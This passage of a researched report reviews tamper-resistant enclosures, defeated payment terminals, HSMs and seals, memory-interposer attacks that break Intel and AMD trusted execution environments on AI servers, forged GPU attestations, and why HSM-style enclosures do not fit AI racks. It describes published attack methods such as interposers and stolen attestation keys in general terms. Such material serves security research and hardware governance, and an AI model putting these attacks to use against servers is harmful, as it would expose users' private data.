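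The team also compared the readings of an automotive accelerometer with the acceleration calculated from the rotation speed. After calibration, the error was below 0.5% above 300 rpm but reached 8% at 95 rpm. Acceleration depends on the square of the speed, so a 0.5% error in acceleration corresponds to an error of about 0.25% in speed, or 2.5 rpm at 1000 rpm, which is precise enough to detect braking.

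Nobody attacked the prototype, so its resistance to attack is argued but untested. The weakest place is the shaft, where the mesh moves slowly and has an opening. The researchers sketch a second rotating disc inside to protect it, but the prototype does not have one. They did not test the air cooling or run the device for long enough to count false alarms.

The argument about false alarms is plausible for a loose threshold. If the speed halves, the acceleration falls to a quarter, from 110 g to about 28 g. The 2011 Tohoku earthquake shook the ground at only about 0.3 g, so an alarm set to trigger at half speed would not respond to earthquakes or minor knocks. A tighter threshold would be more prone to false alarms, because a 1% drop in speed changes the acceleration by only about 2 g, and a hard enough knock might do the same unless the mounting absorbs it.

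HIIG, the researchers' institute in Berlin, says inertial HSMs can protect whole servers, with about a hundred times the space, computing power and cooling capacity of conventional HSMs. The published measurements come from the small prototype. The slides for Götte and Scheuermann's talk, also called *Can't touch this*, show a rack-mounted prototype for more powerful hardware but give no test results for it.

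### How the designs compare with mesh covers

| | Capacitive mesh cover | Radio | Spinning mesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest intrusion detected | 0.3 mm hole | 0.3 mm needle in a desktop computer, 1 mm needle in a running server | None tested |
| Space protected | One side of a circuit board, at most 0.15 litres | Most of a 31-litre server | One or two Raspberry Pis |
| Airflow | None through the cover | Normal fans | Gaps in the mesh, cooling untested |
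| Without power | Secrets stay encrypted | Has to treat power loss as tampering | Needs a battery to keep spinning |
| Attacks tried | Seven drilling attacks, two with repairs | Metal needles through existing holes, simulated cancelling signals | None |

The sizes in the first row measure different things. A mesh detects damage to the wall, so the alarm can go off before anything gets inside, whereas the radio detects objects inside the case, and the holes in the lid had a negligible effect on it. The radio also lacks a mesh's guaranteed detection size, because its sensitivity varies from place to place and only testing can establish it. Götte and Scheuermann's slides similarly describe an earlier radio design as easy to build but without guaranteed sensitivity.

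Radio sensing protected roughly two hundred times as much space as one capacitive cover. Owners can also open a case with radio sensing, close it and record a new reference, and they can stop an inertial HSM for repairs. A false alarm would still erase the secrets, which could be costly across a large cluster, but unlike a false alarm in the IBM 4765, it need not destroy the hardware.

Both designs depend on uninterrupted power, which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) identifies as a possible weakness of active sensing. The radio design could in principle serve as a PUF, but Staat and colleagues say it would be difficult to show that its key is random enough. Götte and Scheuermann estimate that the motor of an inertial HSM would draw up to 10 watts, so a large laptop battery would last about ten hours and a two-day courier delivery would require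 five to ten such batteries.

Cheap meshes have improved in the meantime. *High Fidelity Security Mesh Monitoring using Low-Cost, Embedded Time Domain Reflectometry* (Götte and Scheuermann, 2025) describes a circuit that monitors an ordinary circuit-board mesh by sending electrical pulses through it and measuring the reflections. The components cost less than €10, and the circuit detected every attempt at several kinds of attack, including contact with an oscilloscope probe and fine soldering. This could make it much cheaper to cover large surfaces with a stationary mesh, but the mesh would still block the airflow that a server needs.

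## Certified devices and seals that were defeated

Designers did most of the testing on the prototypes described above. Outsiders can buy a commercial product and look for attacks that its designers and the certification laboratory missed. The published results cover payment terminals, a few HSMs and several hundred tamper-evident seals.

### Two payment terminals

In *Thinking inside the box* (2008), Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson of the University of Cambridge examined the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, then the most widely used PIN terminals in the UK. They bought two of each online for under $20 apiece, one to take apart and one to attack.

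Visa had approved both models. Its rules required a terminal to meet at least one of four conditions: defeating the tamper detection had to cost more than $25,000 per terminal, or inserting a PIN-stealing device had to trigger detection, take more than ten hours, or cost more than $25,000. APACS, the UK banks' trade association, had also approved the Ingenico after a Common Criteria evaluation, which required terminals to resist devices that tap PINs. The researchers concluded that neither model met any of Visa's conditions and that the Ingenico also clearly failed the APACS requirement.

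The Ingenico and Dione terminals both had tamper protection. The Ingenico had a lid switch, contacts under the keypad panel, a mesh across an entire layer of its circuit board and a coarser mesh around the processing module. The Dione could not detect drilling from behind, but its keypad and processor were set in a single block of resin. The keys that protect the bank and the merchant were fairly well guarded in both.

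Customers' data was less protected. During a payment, the card sends its details to the terminal, and the terminal sends the PIN to the card for checking. Both travelled unencrypted over a data line outside the protected zones. The team used cheap everyday materials to read card details and PINs from this line on both models, and did so again on a terminal in a London shop without setting off its alarm. A criminal with this information could make a magnetic-strip copy of the card and withdraw cash in countries that did not yet use chips.

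### Why the evaluation missed the gap

Most of the individual protections worked as intended. An industry insider who had helped design a similar product told the researchers that its modules met or exceeded best practice, but that the designers had no guidance on how each module fitted into the security of the whole system. They could hardly have worked this out from the documentation, because the core specifications, test documents and Visa's additions ran to 3,662 pages, and some important decisions appeared only in banks' confidential papers.

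UK banks had chosen cards that could not encrypt PINs, which the researchers estimated saved about $1 on each of 70 million accounts. The chips also carried a copy of the data on the magnetic strip. These two choices determined what a thief could gain from the data line, but a laboratory testing a terminal had no control over them.

Drimer and colleagues also doubt that anyone could build a small, cheap terminal that met the requirements, because the card slot gives attackers a way in. If they are right, the laboratories should have failed every terminal they tested, which the customers paying for approval would not have wanted.

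The researchers also suggest that manufacturers have a reason to pick a lenient laboratory, since they choose and pay the laboratory themselves. The bodies that license laboratories could discourage this by revoking the licences of careless ones, but they appear never to have done so. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers could not test it because nobody would release the evaluation reports. Without them, it is impossible to tell whether the laboratory overlooked the data line or saw it and judged it acceptable.

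### How the certifiers and makers answered

In November 2007, three months before publication, the team sent a draft to everyone involved. Ingenico and Visa did not answer the team's questions. Verifone, which by then owned the Dione brand, referred the matter to APACS, Visa and GCHQ, the intelligence agency that oversaw Common Criteria certification in Britain.

APACS denied that the evaluations were defective and refused to withdraw the terminals. It argued that the attack was harder than the researchers described, that criminals had simpler methods and that few terminals had been compromised. Some of this may have been true, but it is an argument about how much fraud to expect. Visa's conditions concerned the cost and difficulty of an attack, and the terminals did not meet them. *Failures of Tamper-Proofing in PIN Entry Devices* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2009) later reported that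 a court had convicted a defendant of £2 million of fraud involving tampered terminals, with the potential for another £16 million.

APACS also refused to name the laboratory, and said it knew of no credible evaluation method that made reports public. GCHQ replied that Common Criteria requires publication for certified products. The Ingenico had been "evaluated" under Common Criteria but not "certified", so no government body had supervised the evaluation. GCHQ said it would object to a false claim of certification but not to the word "evaluated". *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*, a question-and-answer page by Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, describes the approval as based on a secret report from an undisclosed laboratory.

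When the study came out, the official list of certified products was called the "List of Evaluated Products". Its operators later renamed it. In November 2009 it still contained no PIN terminals.

### A Level 4 module that exported its keys

In 2001, two other Cambridge researchers extracted keys from the IBM 4758 without touching its enclosure. They exploited a weakness in the Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA), IBM's software for handling PINs and other banking secrets. Their paper, *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*, reports that an insider could combine permitted commands with a brute-force search to obtain every key the software could export.

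The attack required about 20 minutes of access to the module, a $995 circuit board and roughly two days of computing. In *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys*, Clayton and Bond describe a version that collected the necessary data in one ten-minute session. The attacker did not need an accomplice, but did need permissions that perhaps three or four people in a bank would have.

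None of this contradicted the module's certificate. The hardware and firmware were rated Level 4 and the operating system Level 3, but the University of Cambridge researchers explain in their answers to common questions that the certification did not cover the CCA. They ask what assurance a bank gets from a certificate that leaves out the software through which it uses the module. The physical rating was still useful to a bank worried about a repair engineer with a drill, but it was irrelevant to the threat from a dishonest manager with a valid login.

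IBM released a corrected version in February 2002 that divided key loading so that no single person could misuse it. Arnold (2002), replying for IBM on a security mailing list, said there were no reports of anyone using the method against a 4758.

### Later failures of HSMs

Other HSMs have failed in the same way. *Tamper Resistance* describes how researchers found a function in the software of the Chrysalis-ITS Luna CA3 that let them authorise the export of live keys without logging in. In 2019 two researchers at Ledger, a cryptocurrency wallet maker, broke into Gemalto's SafeNet ProtectServer HSM. Ledger's *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!* (2019) reports 14 vulnerabilities.

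The SafeNet attack exposed every secret in the module. It also allowed the attacker to install altered firmware that would survive later updates, so applying Gemalto's patch did not guarantee that an already compromised module was clean. CERT-EU's *A Hardware Security Module is found not immune to hacking* (2019) notes that the module had a Level 3 certificate.

A more recent failure, which needed no attacker, emerged in October 2026. Eight root certificates from the Indian company eMudhra, which browsers used to verify websites, had private keys with one byte of randomness instead of 48, allowing only 256 possible values. According to OpenNET's *Проблемные корневые сертификаты eMudhra были сгенерированы в HSM и прошли независимый аудит* (2026), eMudhra says it generated the keys in Level 3 HSMs and that a fault in encrypting and decrypting them produced a second, weak set. The cause is still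 unclear. The certificates passed an independent audit, and the company says nobody noticed the fault because private keys never leave the HSM unencrypted. If so, the HSM's protection against theft also prevented eMudhra from seeing that the keys were weak.

Entrust's nShield network HSMs house a certified module inside a larger appliance. Researchers at Google found that an attacker could open the appliance without leaving evidence, as NIST's *CVE-2025-59703 Detail* (2025) records. A related entry, releasealert.dev's *CVE-2025-59696*, describes a way to alter or erase the appliance's record of tampering.

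Entrust's *Understanding the nShield Connect Appliance Security Advisory, published August 28, 2025* (2025) stresses that the testers reached neither the inner module nor its keys. Entrust adds that the attack requires physical access, advises customers to keep the appliance in a secure place, and says it knows of no case in which the attack was used against them. It issued a software update that blocks the USB port used in the demonstration.

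The certificate again covered less than a buyer might assume, because the Level 3 boundary is around the inner module, according to Entrust's *Physical security of the HSM*. The outer case, which has a holographic seal and tamper switches, is outside that boundary. The manual's instructions are for owners to inspect the seal before installation and at regular intervals, but inspection would not reveal that an attacker had lifted the seal and replaced it undamaged. An update that closes a USB port does not make the seal harder to lift.

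### Hundreds of seals

The largest body of research on tamper evidence comes from a vulnerability assessment team led by Roger Johnston, first at Los Alamos and later at Argonne, both US national laboratories. The team attacked seals used on cargo, utility meters, medicines and nuclear material. They counted a seal as defeated if they could open and reseal it, or replace it with a counterfeit, without an inspector noticing.

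In *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* (1995), Johnston, Garcia and Grace reported defeating all 79 seal designs they examined. In *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, Johnston and Garcia extended the work to 94 designs, including 28 adhesive tapes and three electronic seals, and again defeated every one. Their 132 attacks took 3 seconds to 125 minutes, averaging 4.3 minutes, and cost $0.15 to $750.

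By 2006 the total was 244 seal designs and 393 attacks. *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) gives these results for the fastest attack on each seal by one well-practised person with low-tech tools.

| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to carry out the attack | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of attacking another seal of the same design | $0.62 | $0.09 |
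| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of seals took far more effort than the rest. A seal's price was a poor guide to how much effort it took to defeat. The most expensive seal cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest, but each extra dollar added only about 0.3 seconds to the attack time on average. Devising an attack was quick, but becoming proficient at it often took much longer.

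These times are much shorter than the two hours that a module had to withstand under NIST's old guidance on seals and closed enclosures. Almost all of the 132 attacks in the earlier study took less than two hours. The comparison is rough, because NIST's testers worked under restrictions that Johnston's team did not have.

### Whether the inspector would have noticed

A defeat time is hard to interpret without knowing how the seal was inspected. When a seal had a known application, Johnston's team used the inspection procedure from that application. Otherwise, it followed the manufacturer's recommended procedure or, if there was none, devised one it considered typical.

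The evidence that inspectors would have missed the attacks varies in quality. The team ran blind or double-blind tests with real users or inspectors for only 7% of the 393 attacks, and informal tests for another 7%. For 22%, the team demonstrated the attack and the users agreed that it would work. For 30%, a briefing convinced them. For the remaining 34%, about 134 attacks, the team relied on its own judgement. Johnston's figures are therefore strong evidence that skilled people can reseal these devices quickly, but weaker evidence of how often inspectors would miss the attack.

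One experiment suggests that inspectors are easy to fool. At a 2006 symposium, 71 tamper-detection experts examined packaging, some of which a student on the research team had tampered with using simple methods. *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection* (Johnston and Warner, 2010) reports that the experts did no better than random guessing. The experiment tested packaging rather than security seals, and experts who know a particular product and its likely attacks might do better.

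Johnston and Warner agree that a seal is no better than the way people use it, from manufacture and storage to inspection and disposal. Johnston found simple, inexpensive countermeasures for 60% of the attacks, and these more often involved changing how the seal is installed and inspected than changing the seal itself. He recommends training inspectors with samples of attacked seals. In a data centre, the same label could therefore be useful evidence if trained staff regularly compare it with reference photographs, but nearly worthless if a guard only checks that it is there.

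The team also proposed "anti-evidence" seals, which store a secret when someone closes them and erase it when someone opens them. An attacker then has no damage to hide and cannot make a convincing counterfeit without knowing the secret. This is essentially zeroisation applied to a seal, with similar drawbacks such as limited battery life and false alarms. The team had built more than 20 prototypes by 2010, but Johnston and Warner complained that nobody was interested in better seals.

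### Why so little is known about Level 4 enclosures

Researchers mostly break devices they can afford to ruin. A PIN terminal cost the Cambridge team less than $20, while a 4758 cost around $4,000. Level 4 modules are also scarcer. *Tamper Resistance* estimates that tens of thousands of HSMs of all kinds are in use, compared with billions of single-chip security devices. Friendly manufacturers supplied Anderson's group with their competitors' products to break.

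The published evidence is thin even for terminals. More than 200 types had been on sale in Europe, and the Cambridge study was the first open evaluation of any of them. Its findings mattered to many customers because the team chose market leaders, but they do not show how common such gaps were.

No published attack seems to have gone through a Level 4 envelope and reached the keys. This may be because the enclosures are very good. Anderson writes that the best modules withstand all known types of physical attack, whereas experts often found Level 3 devices easy to attack. Less elaborate barriers have failed. In 2018 Sergei Skorobogatov exposed the live, battery-powered chip in a Vasco Digipass 270, a small authentication device. Anderson takes this as proof that a good laboratory can get past sensing wires set in epoxy.

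But the absence of published attacks could also mean that few people have tried, or that successful attackers kept quiet. An intelligence agency would have no reason to announce a working attack, and commercial laboratories test under confidentiality agreements. Drimer and colleagues had to protect the identities of merchants who helped them, because the merchants feared retaliation from their banks.

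Strength is a reasonable explanation for the 4758's clean history, because a skilled team spent years attacking the device and reported that the attempt had failed. For most other Level 4 modules, no comparable attempt is on record. Their clean history is weak evidence of strength, and a buyer should not treat it as equivalent to the 4758's.

### Secret or open designs

Keeping an enclosure's design secret makes it harder to attack, which is why secrecy earns some credit in attack potential scores. Publishing a physical weakness can also do lasting harm. IBM corrected the CCA with a software release, but software can't fix a flawed mesh, so the enclosure stays vulnerable until its owner replaces it.

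Industry executives told Anderson that until about 1995 customers would not pay for serious security in smart cards, and that manufacturers relied partly on small components and obscure designs. This was adequate while nobody had much to gain from an attack, but that changed when satellite broadcasters began encrypting popular programmes, and students and pirates across Europe began trying to break the cards.

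Secrecy is also less useful when attackers can buy the product. Johnston's team needed a median of 12 minutes to devise an attack on a seal, so hiding its design would have delayed them only briefly. Attackers can also apply what they learn from one copy to the others, unless the layout varies from copy to copy, as it does in IBM's modules.

The case for openness is that outsiders find faults that the maker and its laboratory have missed or left alone. IBM's engineers published much about the 4758's protection, as the University of Cambridge researchers note, and its enclosure still has no known break. IBM had known about this type of attack on the 4758's software for almost a year when the researchers published in November 2001, and its manual from that September showed no sign of a fix. IBM released a corrected version within three months of publication. That version also fixed other faults,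 which the researchers presume IBM found because the publicity led it to examine the code more closely.

Publicity did not have the same effect on the PIN terminals, which APACS kept in service even after the Cambridge team demonstrated the attack on television. A survey done mostly in 2005, with help from Ingenico engineers, had already described the kinds of weakness that the team later exploited.

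Drimer and colleagues propose that certification bodies pay outsiders for each vulnerability they find in a certified product that the public has to rely on. The reward would be $10,000 or $100,000, depending on how thorough the original evaluation was meant to be, so a careless laboratory would cost its regulator money. Finders would be paid only if they gave the maker time to respond before publishing (responsible disclosure).

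A manufacturer could also keep the layout of its mesh secret while publishing which attacks the laboratory tried, which parts the boundary included and what the certificate did not cover. Drimer and colleagues ask for something similar, a public document of a few pages that lists the threats to a system and the component that protects against each. Such a document would have shown that nothing protected the terminals' data line, without revealing the position of any sensor.

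*Open-source Integrated HSM for hardware security* (Russinovich and Dighe, 2026) presents Microsoft's open-source HSM technology. Open code makes it easier for outsiders to find faults like those in the CCA, but to test an enclosure, they still need specimens they can destroy.

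## Physical attacks on AI servers that have no enclosure

AI servers now in use have no tamper-responsive shell, so no alarm goes off when someone opens one and touches the circuit board. They depend instead on trusted execution environments (TEEs) inside their chips. TDXRay, a paper describing a software attack on Intel processors, lists Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI among the companies that publicly rely on such technology to keep AI queries private. In autumn 2025, researchers showed that anyone with access to the board could defeat several of these TEEs with cheap equipment.

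### How a TEE encrypts memory and reports its state

A server processor keeps most of its working data in memory modules that plug into the board. With a trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor encrypts what it writes to a protected area of this memory and blocks other software from that area, including the server operator's own operating system. The current versions, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, while Intel's older SGX can protect a single program.

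A TEE also provides attestation. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that the processor signs a report on its own state and the software it is running, using a key derived from a secret in the chip and certified by the manufacturer. A remote customer can therefore check that a genuine processor is running the expected software before sending it any data.

Nvidia's recent GPUs have their own TEE, which Nvidia calls Confidential Computing, but it works only alongside a processor with TDX or AMD's equivalent. The customer checks one report from the processor and another from the GPU. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the GPU releases the session keys only after these checks succeed.

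Nvidia removed encryption from the links between GPUs on its eight-GPU Hopper servers for speed, but the later Blackwell generation encrypts these links. Sources disagree about whether Blackwell also encrypts the GPU's own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that it does, though no cloud provider then offered Blackwell chips in confidential mode. According to *CloakLM* (2026), both generations only control access to this memory and store model weights there unencrypted, because encryption would slow down every access. This memory is in the same package as the GPU, so it is harder to reach than the processor's plug-in memory modules.

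### Which attacks the makers exclude

Nvidia's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists protection against "basic physical attacks" as one goal. These include attacks using interposers, devices that sit on the connection between two components, including those on the processor's memory. The paper excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from its scope.

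But Nvidia's goal depends on Intel and AMD to protect the processor's memory, and both exclude interposer attacks from the protection they promise. Intel (2025) cites its own 2021 publication, which described its memory encryption as giving limited confidentiality against physical attackers and no protection against altered or replayed data. AMD cites a similar exclusion in its technical paper on SEV-SNP.

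Nertney and Mandakolathur write in the white paper that if the same message always produced the same encrypted data, an observer could learn something about its contents. Nvidia therefore varies the encryption for every message between processor and GPU. Intel's and AMD's server processors do not vary the encryption of their own memory in this way. As long as the key stays the same, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted data, so an observer can recognise repeated values and sometimes work out what they are.

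SGX on desktop processors used to vary the encryption with every write, but it could protect only 512 MB of memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel stopped varying the encryption this way on servers in order to protect up to 1 TB.

### Three attacks on server memory

Researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham carried out the Battering RAM attack, and a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University followed with WireTap and then TEE.fail. All three attacks used an interposer between the processor and its memory. The costs come from KU Leuven, SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, and Chuang and colleagues. The Intel models come from Intel's statements.

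| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory generation | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Intel processors | 3rd generation Xeon | 3rd generation Xeon | 4th and 5th generation Xeon, Xeon 6 |
| AMD processors | EPYC with SEV-SNP | None reported | Zen 5 EPYC with SEV-SNP |
| Cost of equipment | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| What the attackers obtained | Ability to read and change protected memory | SGX attestation key | SGX and TDX attestation keys, signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |

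TEE.fail extended the problem to current servers, which use DDR5, the newer generation of memory. Its Intel targets were fully updated, and Intel's attestation system rated them as trustworthy, so a customer who checked their reports would have seen nothing wrong. On the AMD machine, a newer feature hid the encrypted memory from the host's software but not from a device on the board. KU Leuven says that Battering RAM leaves no trace, so a later inspection of the server might not reveal it either.

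Earlier work had put the cost of an interposer set-up at about $170,000. Nobody seems to have published an attack potential score for TEE.fail. Under ENISA's scheme, the score would fall by four points across the two phases if this price drop led evaluators to treat the equipment as specialised rather than bespoke.

The $1,000 covers only equipment, not the team's months of work. The team also needed control of the server's operating system and a good understanding of how Intel's processors use memory. Most of this effort counts as identification, though. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a news report that calls TEE.fail a "three-minute attack", so repeating it is probably much easier than developing it.

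### Why GPU attestations are affected too

In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues could use a stolen Intel key to sign reports for a computer that had no active TEE, and customers' software would accept them as genuine. They did not break the GPU's own protection, but they could present an authentic Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. Only the forged processor report connected that attestation to the customer's server.

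The team tried this on two applications built with software from Phala Network, one of them a front end for a language model. Both passed Nvidia's attestation while running with no TEE protection. An operator could have read everything users typed while the users' software reported that the server was secure.

A stolen attestation key is also worth more than the data on one server, because the thief can use it to vouch for any number of other machines until the manufacturer or the customers stop accepting it. In the invented HSM attack used earlier to explain attack potential, each further key took up to another 40 hours of work, whereas here the attacker may need to open only one server. Some customers' own designs make this worse. Secret Network, a blockchain system, gave all its nodes the same master key, and Chuang and colleagues obtained it by attacking a single node.

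### How Intel and AMD responded

AMD declined to fix either problem, saying that physical attacks are outside the threat model of SEV-SNP. It gave this reason in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (AMD, 2025), its answer to the Battering RAM team, and in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (AMD, 2025).

Intel took the same position on scope and repeated it in its announcement on *TEE.fail* (2025). It did not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It pointed to an optional integrity mode on 5th generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, which can help against attacks that redirect memory accesses, like Battering RAM. Intel does not claim that this mode stops an attacker who only reads the memory, as in WireTap and TEE.fail. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that an update cannot change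 the encryption in existing processors.

Schneier, a security writer, objects that physical access is exactly the threat that secure enclaves are supposed to deal with. The makers can reply that they had published the exclusion of physical attacks years earlier, and that TEEs still protect against malicious software on the same server. Chuang and colleagues partly support the makers, agreeing that Intel and AMD designed server TEEs for data centres whose operators provide the physical security. But many customers use TEEs because they do not want to trust the operator, so the exclusion removes much of their reason for using one. Rob Stubbs, a reader commenting on Schneier's post, thought that protecting a whole system against physical threats would take anti-tamper mechanisms like those in HSMs.

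### Newer racks and later attacks

In January 2026 Nvidia announced the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack that encrypts every connection across its 72 GPUs and 36 processors, VentureBeat reports. On Blackwell servers, a protected virtual machine could include at most eight GPUs. The new rack uses Nvidia's own processors, which support confidential computing themselves, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. The rack therefore no longer depends on Intel's or AMD's memory encryption.

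This encryption should stop simple eavesdropping between chips. It might not stop an attack like TEE.fail, which worked on Intel and AMD machines whose memory was also encrypted. That depends on whether the encryption of the processor's memory changes with every write, and nobody seems to have published an independent physical test of the rack. VentureBeat goes too far in writing that encryption proves nobody has tampered with the environment. Attestation can show which software is running, but TEE.fail succeeded on machines with a clean attestation report.

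AMD has since made an exception to its policy and released fixes for another attack it considered out of scope. *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (AMD, 2026) discloses the attack, which requires physical access and targets the security processor inside AMD's EPYC chips. The first fixes came out in November 2025. AMD could fix the flaw because it was in firmware, whereas the memory encryption is part of the hardware.

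Other recent attacks do not need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. According to Tom's Hardware, another attack, Fabricked, lets a malicious cloud host read a protected virtual machine and forge AMD's attestation reports. An enclosure would not have prevented either attack, just as the IBM 4758's enclosure did not prevent researchers from extracting keys through the device's software.

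### Checking who holds the server

As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix, so customers need another way to rule out a server that an attacker can open. One approach is to check who manages the server, as in Sakurai's design, TEE Anchor. An organisation signs a certificate for the unique number of each processor it owns. The customer compares this number with the one in the attestation report and rejects the server if they differ. This works even if the attacker has stolen a key from another processor, because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to the processor it came from. In tests of the prototype, every operation took less than 10 milliseconds.

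Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD offers one to cloud providers. Proof of Cloud, an alliance of organisations, keeps a shared register of processors and their locations, and its members may have to visit a machine before adding it.

These schemes rely on the organisation's guards and staff in place of the missing physical protection. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines, so a dishonest technician could still fit an interposer. The schemes also don't help when the suspected attacker is the owner, such as a company trying to escape limits on how it uses its accelerators, because the certificate would correctly show that the server belongs to the company even if the company had tampered with it.

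### Recognising a GPU without its key

A regulator may want to check that a GPU is still in the country where its owner declared it to be. A server can send the GPU a challenge and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the GPU is at most 1,500 km from the server. The GPU normally identifies itself with a key stored on the chip. If an attacker extracts the key, a decoy can answer while the real GPU is somewhere else.

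*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying the GPU by small manufacturing differences instead. Its program makes different parts of the chip race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed varies from chip to chip. The server sends a new random number each time to change the race, so an attacker cannot simply replay an old answer.

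The researchers ran the program ten times on each of 24 rented Nvidia H200 GPUs, for each of two random numbers. Eight of the ten runs served as the reference and the other two as the test. A single test run matched the right GPU 98.8% of the time. Using the better match of two runs raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval from 98.5% to 100%. At 98.5%, a regulator checking 100,000 GPUs would get 1,500 wrong results in each round. Telling that many chips apart would probably also be harder than telling 24 apart.

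Timing is a bigger problem because each run takes about 2.9 seconds. An attacker who made the program 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of more than 4,000 km. Tee and Happel acknowledge this risk and the risk that someone could simulate a GPU's fingerprint. They have not yet shown that fingerprints stay stable as chips age, are moved or change temperature.

The method could reveal that a GPU has moved, but unlike the mesh covers described earlier, it does not detect someone opening the server around the GPU. An interposer on the processor's memory, for example, would leave the GPU's fingerprint unchanged.

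### Whether an enclosure would have helped

Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail all required someone to fit a device to the board. They are strong evidence that access to the board is enough to defeat these TEEs, because two separate teams succeeded on commercial processors from both major makers. All three were research demonstrations, so they don't show how often anyone has used such attacks to steal data.

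If the board were inside a tamper-responsive enclosure, the cost of the attack would depend mainly on the cost of getting through the enclosure. None of the three experiments measured this, because the servers had no enclosure. The protection would also depend on when the enclosure becomes active. IBM's modules are active from the moment they leave the factory, but an enclosure added in the data centre could not detect an interposer fitted during shipping.

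## Why certified enclosures do not fit AI racks

The enclosures that protect HSMs surround small, cool cards with few connections. An AI rack uses thousands of times more power, sends thousands of times more data through its wall and needs regular repairs, so a larger version of the same enclosure would not suit it.

### One card and one rack

IBM is one of only two companies that Petrie and Aarne found selling Level 4 devices in 2025. Its 4770 card came out in 2022, and IBM still calls it the latest generation. NIST's *Certificate #4558* rates the card at Level 4 under FIPS 140-2 and has a sunset date of 21 September 2026. No FIPS 140-3 certificate seems to have replaced it yet.

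The closest equivalent on the AI side is Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 Rubin accelerators in 18 server trays, which Nvidia says is in full production. Server maker GIGABYTE's specification, *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, lists the rack's dimensions and network ports. GIGABYTE's *AI DLC POD NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* puts its power at up to 240 kW, and Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* sizes the cooling for 227 kW. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) reports that one Rubin accelerator can draw 2,300 W, compared with 1,000 to 1,400 W for the previous generation, Blackwell. That is nearly twice the 1,200 W that Petrie and Aarne used in 2025.

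The prices below are Morgan Stanley estimates reported by Tom's Hardware. The tray size and warranties come from Lenovo's guide to the GB300 NVL72, the Blackwell version of the rack, which has trays of the same standard height.

| | IBM 4770 card | Rubin accelerator | Server tray | Vera Rubin rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | None | 1 | 4 | 72 |
| Maximum power | 23 W | 2,300 W | About 10 kW | 240 kW |
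| Cooling | Air over the outside, at least 1.5 m/s | Liquid | Liquid | Liquid, about 340 litres a minute |
| Surface to protect | 0.02 m² | 0.04 m² | 0.8 m² | 9.7 m² |
| Data through the wall, both directions | 2 GB/s | Over 3 TB/s | About 14 TB/s | 32 TB/s |
| Operating temperature | Air at 5 to 40 °C | Same coolant as the rack | Same coolant as the rack | Coolant enters at 45 °C |
| Service life | Not stated | Not stated | 3- or 5-year warranty | 3-year warranty |
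| Price | Not stated | $55,000 | $230,000 for the main chips | $7.8 million |

Some of these values are calculated. The card's surface area is that of both faces of a half-height, half-length card, and the accelerator's is that of two of the 140 mm covers that Immler and colleagues drilled. IBM's data sheet for the 4770 lists no price or service life, but the much older 4758 cost around $4,000.

The rack uses about 10,000 times as much power as the card but has only about 400 times as much surface area. Each square metre of its wall would therefore have to let out about 25 times as much heat as the card's.

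Temperature limits are another mismatch. The 4770 can permanently disable itself outside its specified conditions. The air around it must not exceed 40 °C during operation, which is cooler than the liquid entering a Vera Rubin rack. In transit, the card must stay above −34 °C, whereas Lenovo allows a switched-off GB300 rack to reach −40 °C. A rack with the 4770's sensors could therefore permanently disable itself in conditions that would not harm its other parts.

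AI hardware also changes faster than cryptographic hardware. While IBM has kept the same card since 2022, Nvidia has moved from Blackwell to Rubin, and Tom's Hardware expects the next version, Rubin Ultra, to draw 3,600 W per package. An enclosure that takes several years to design and certify could be obsolete by the time it is ready.

### Five hundred covers for one rack

The surface of a box with width w, depth d and height h is

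A = 2 × (wd + wh + dh)

A rack measuring 0.6 × 1.2 × 2.2 m has a surface area of 2 × (0.72 + 1.32 + 2.64) = 9.4 m². The cover in the published drilling tests measures 0.14 × 0.14 m, or 0.0196 m², so it would take about 480 of them to enclose the rack. GIGABYTE's rack is 10 cm taller, which raises the surface area to 9.7 m² and the number of covers to about 500.

A mesh with 0.15 mm tracks and 0.15 mm gaps has about 3.3 km of track per square metre in each layer. One layer around the whole rack would contain about 32 km of track, and a single break could set off the alarm.

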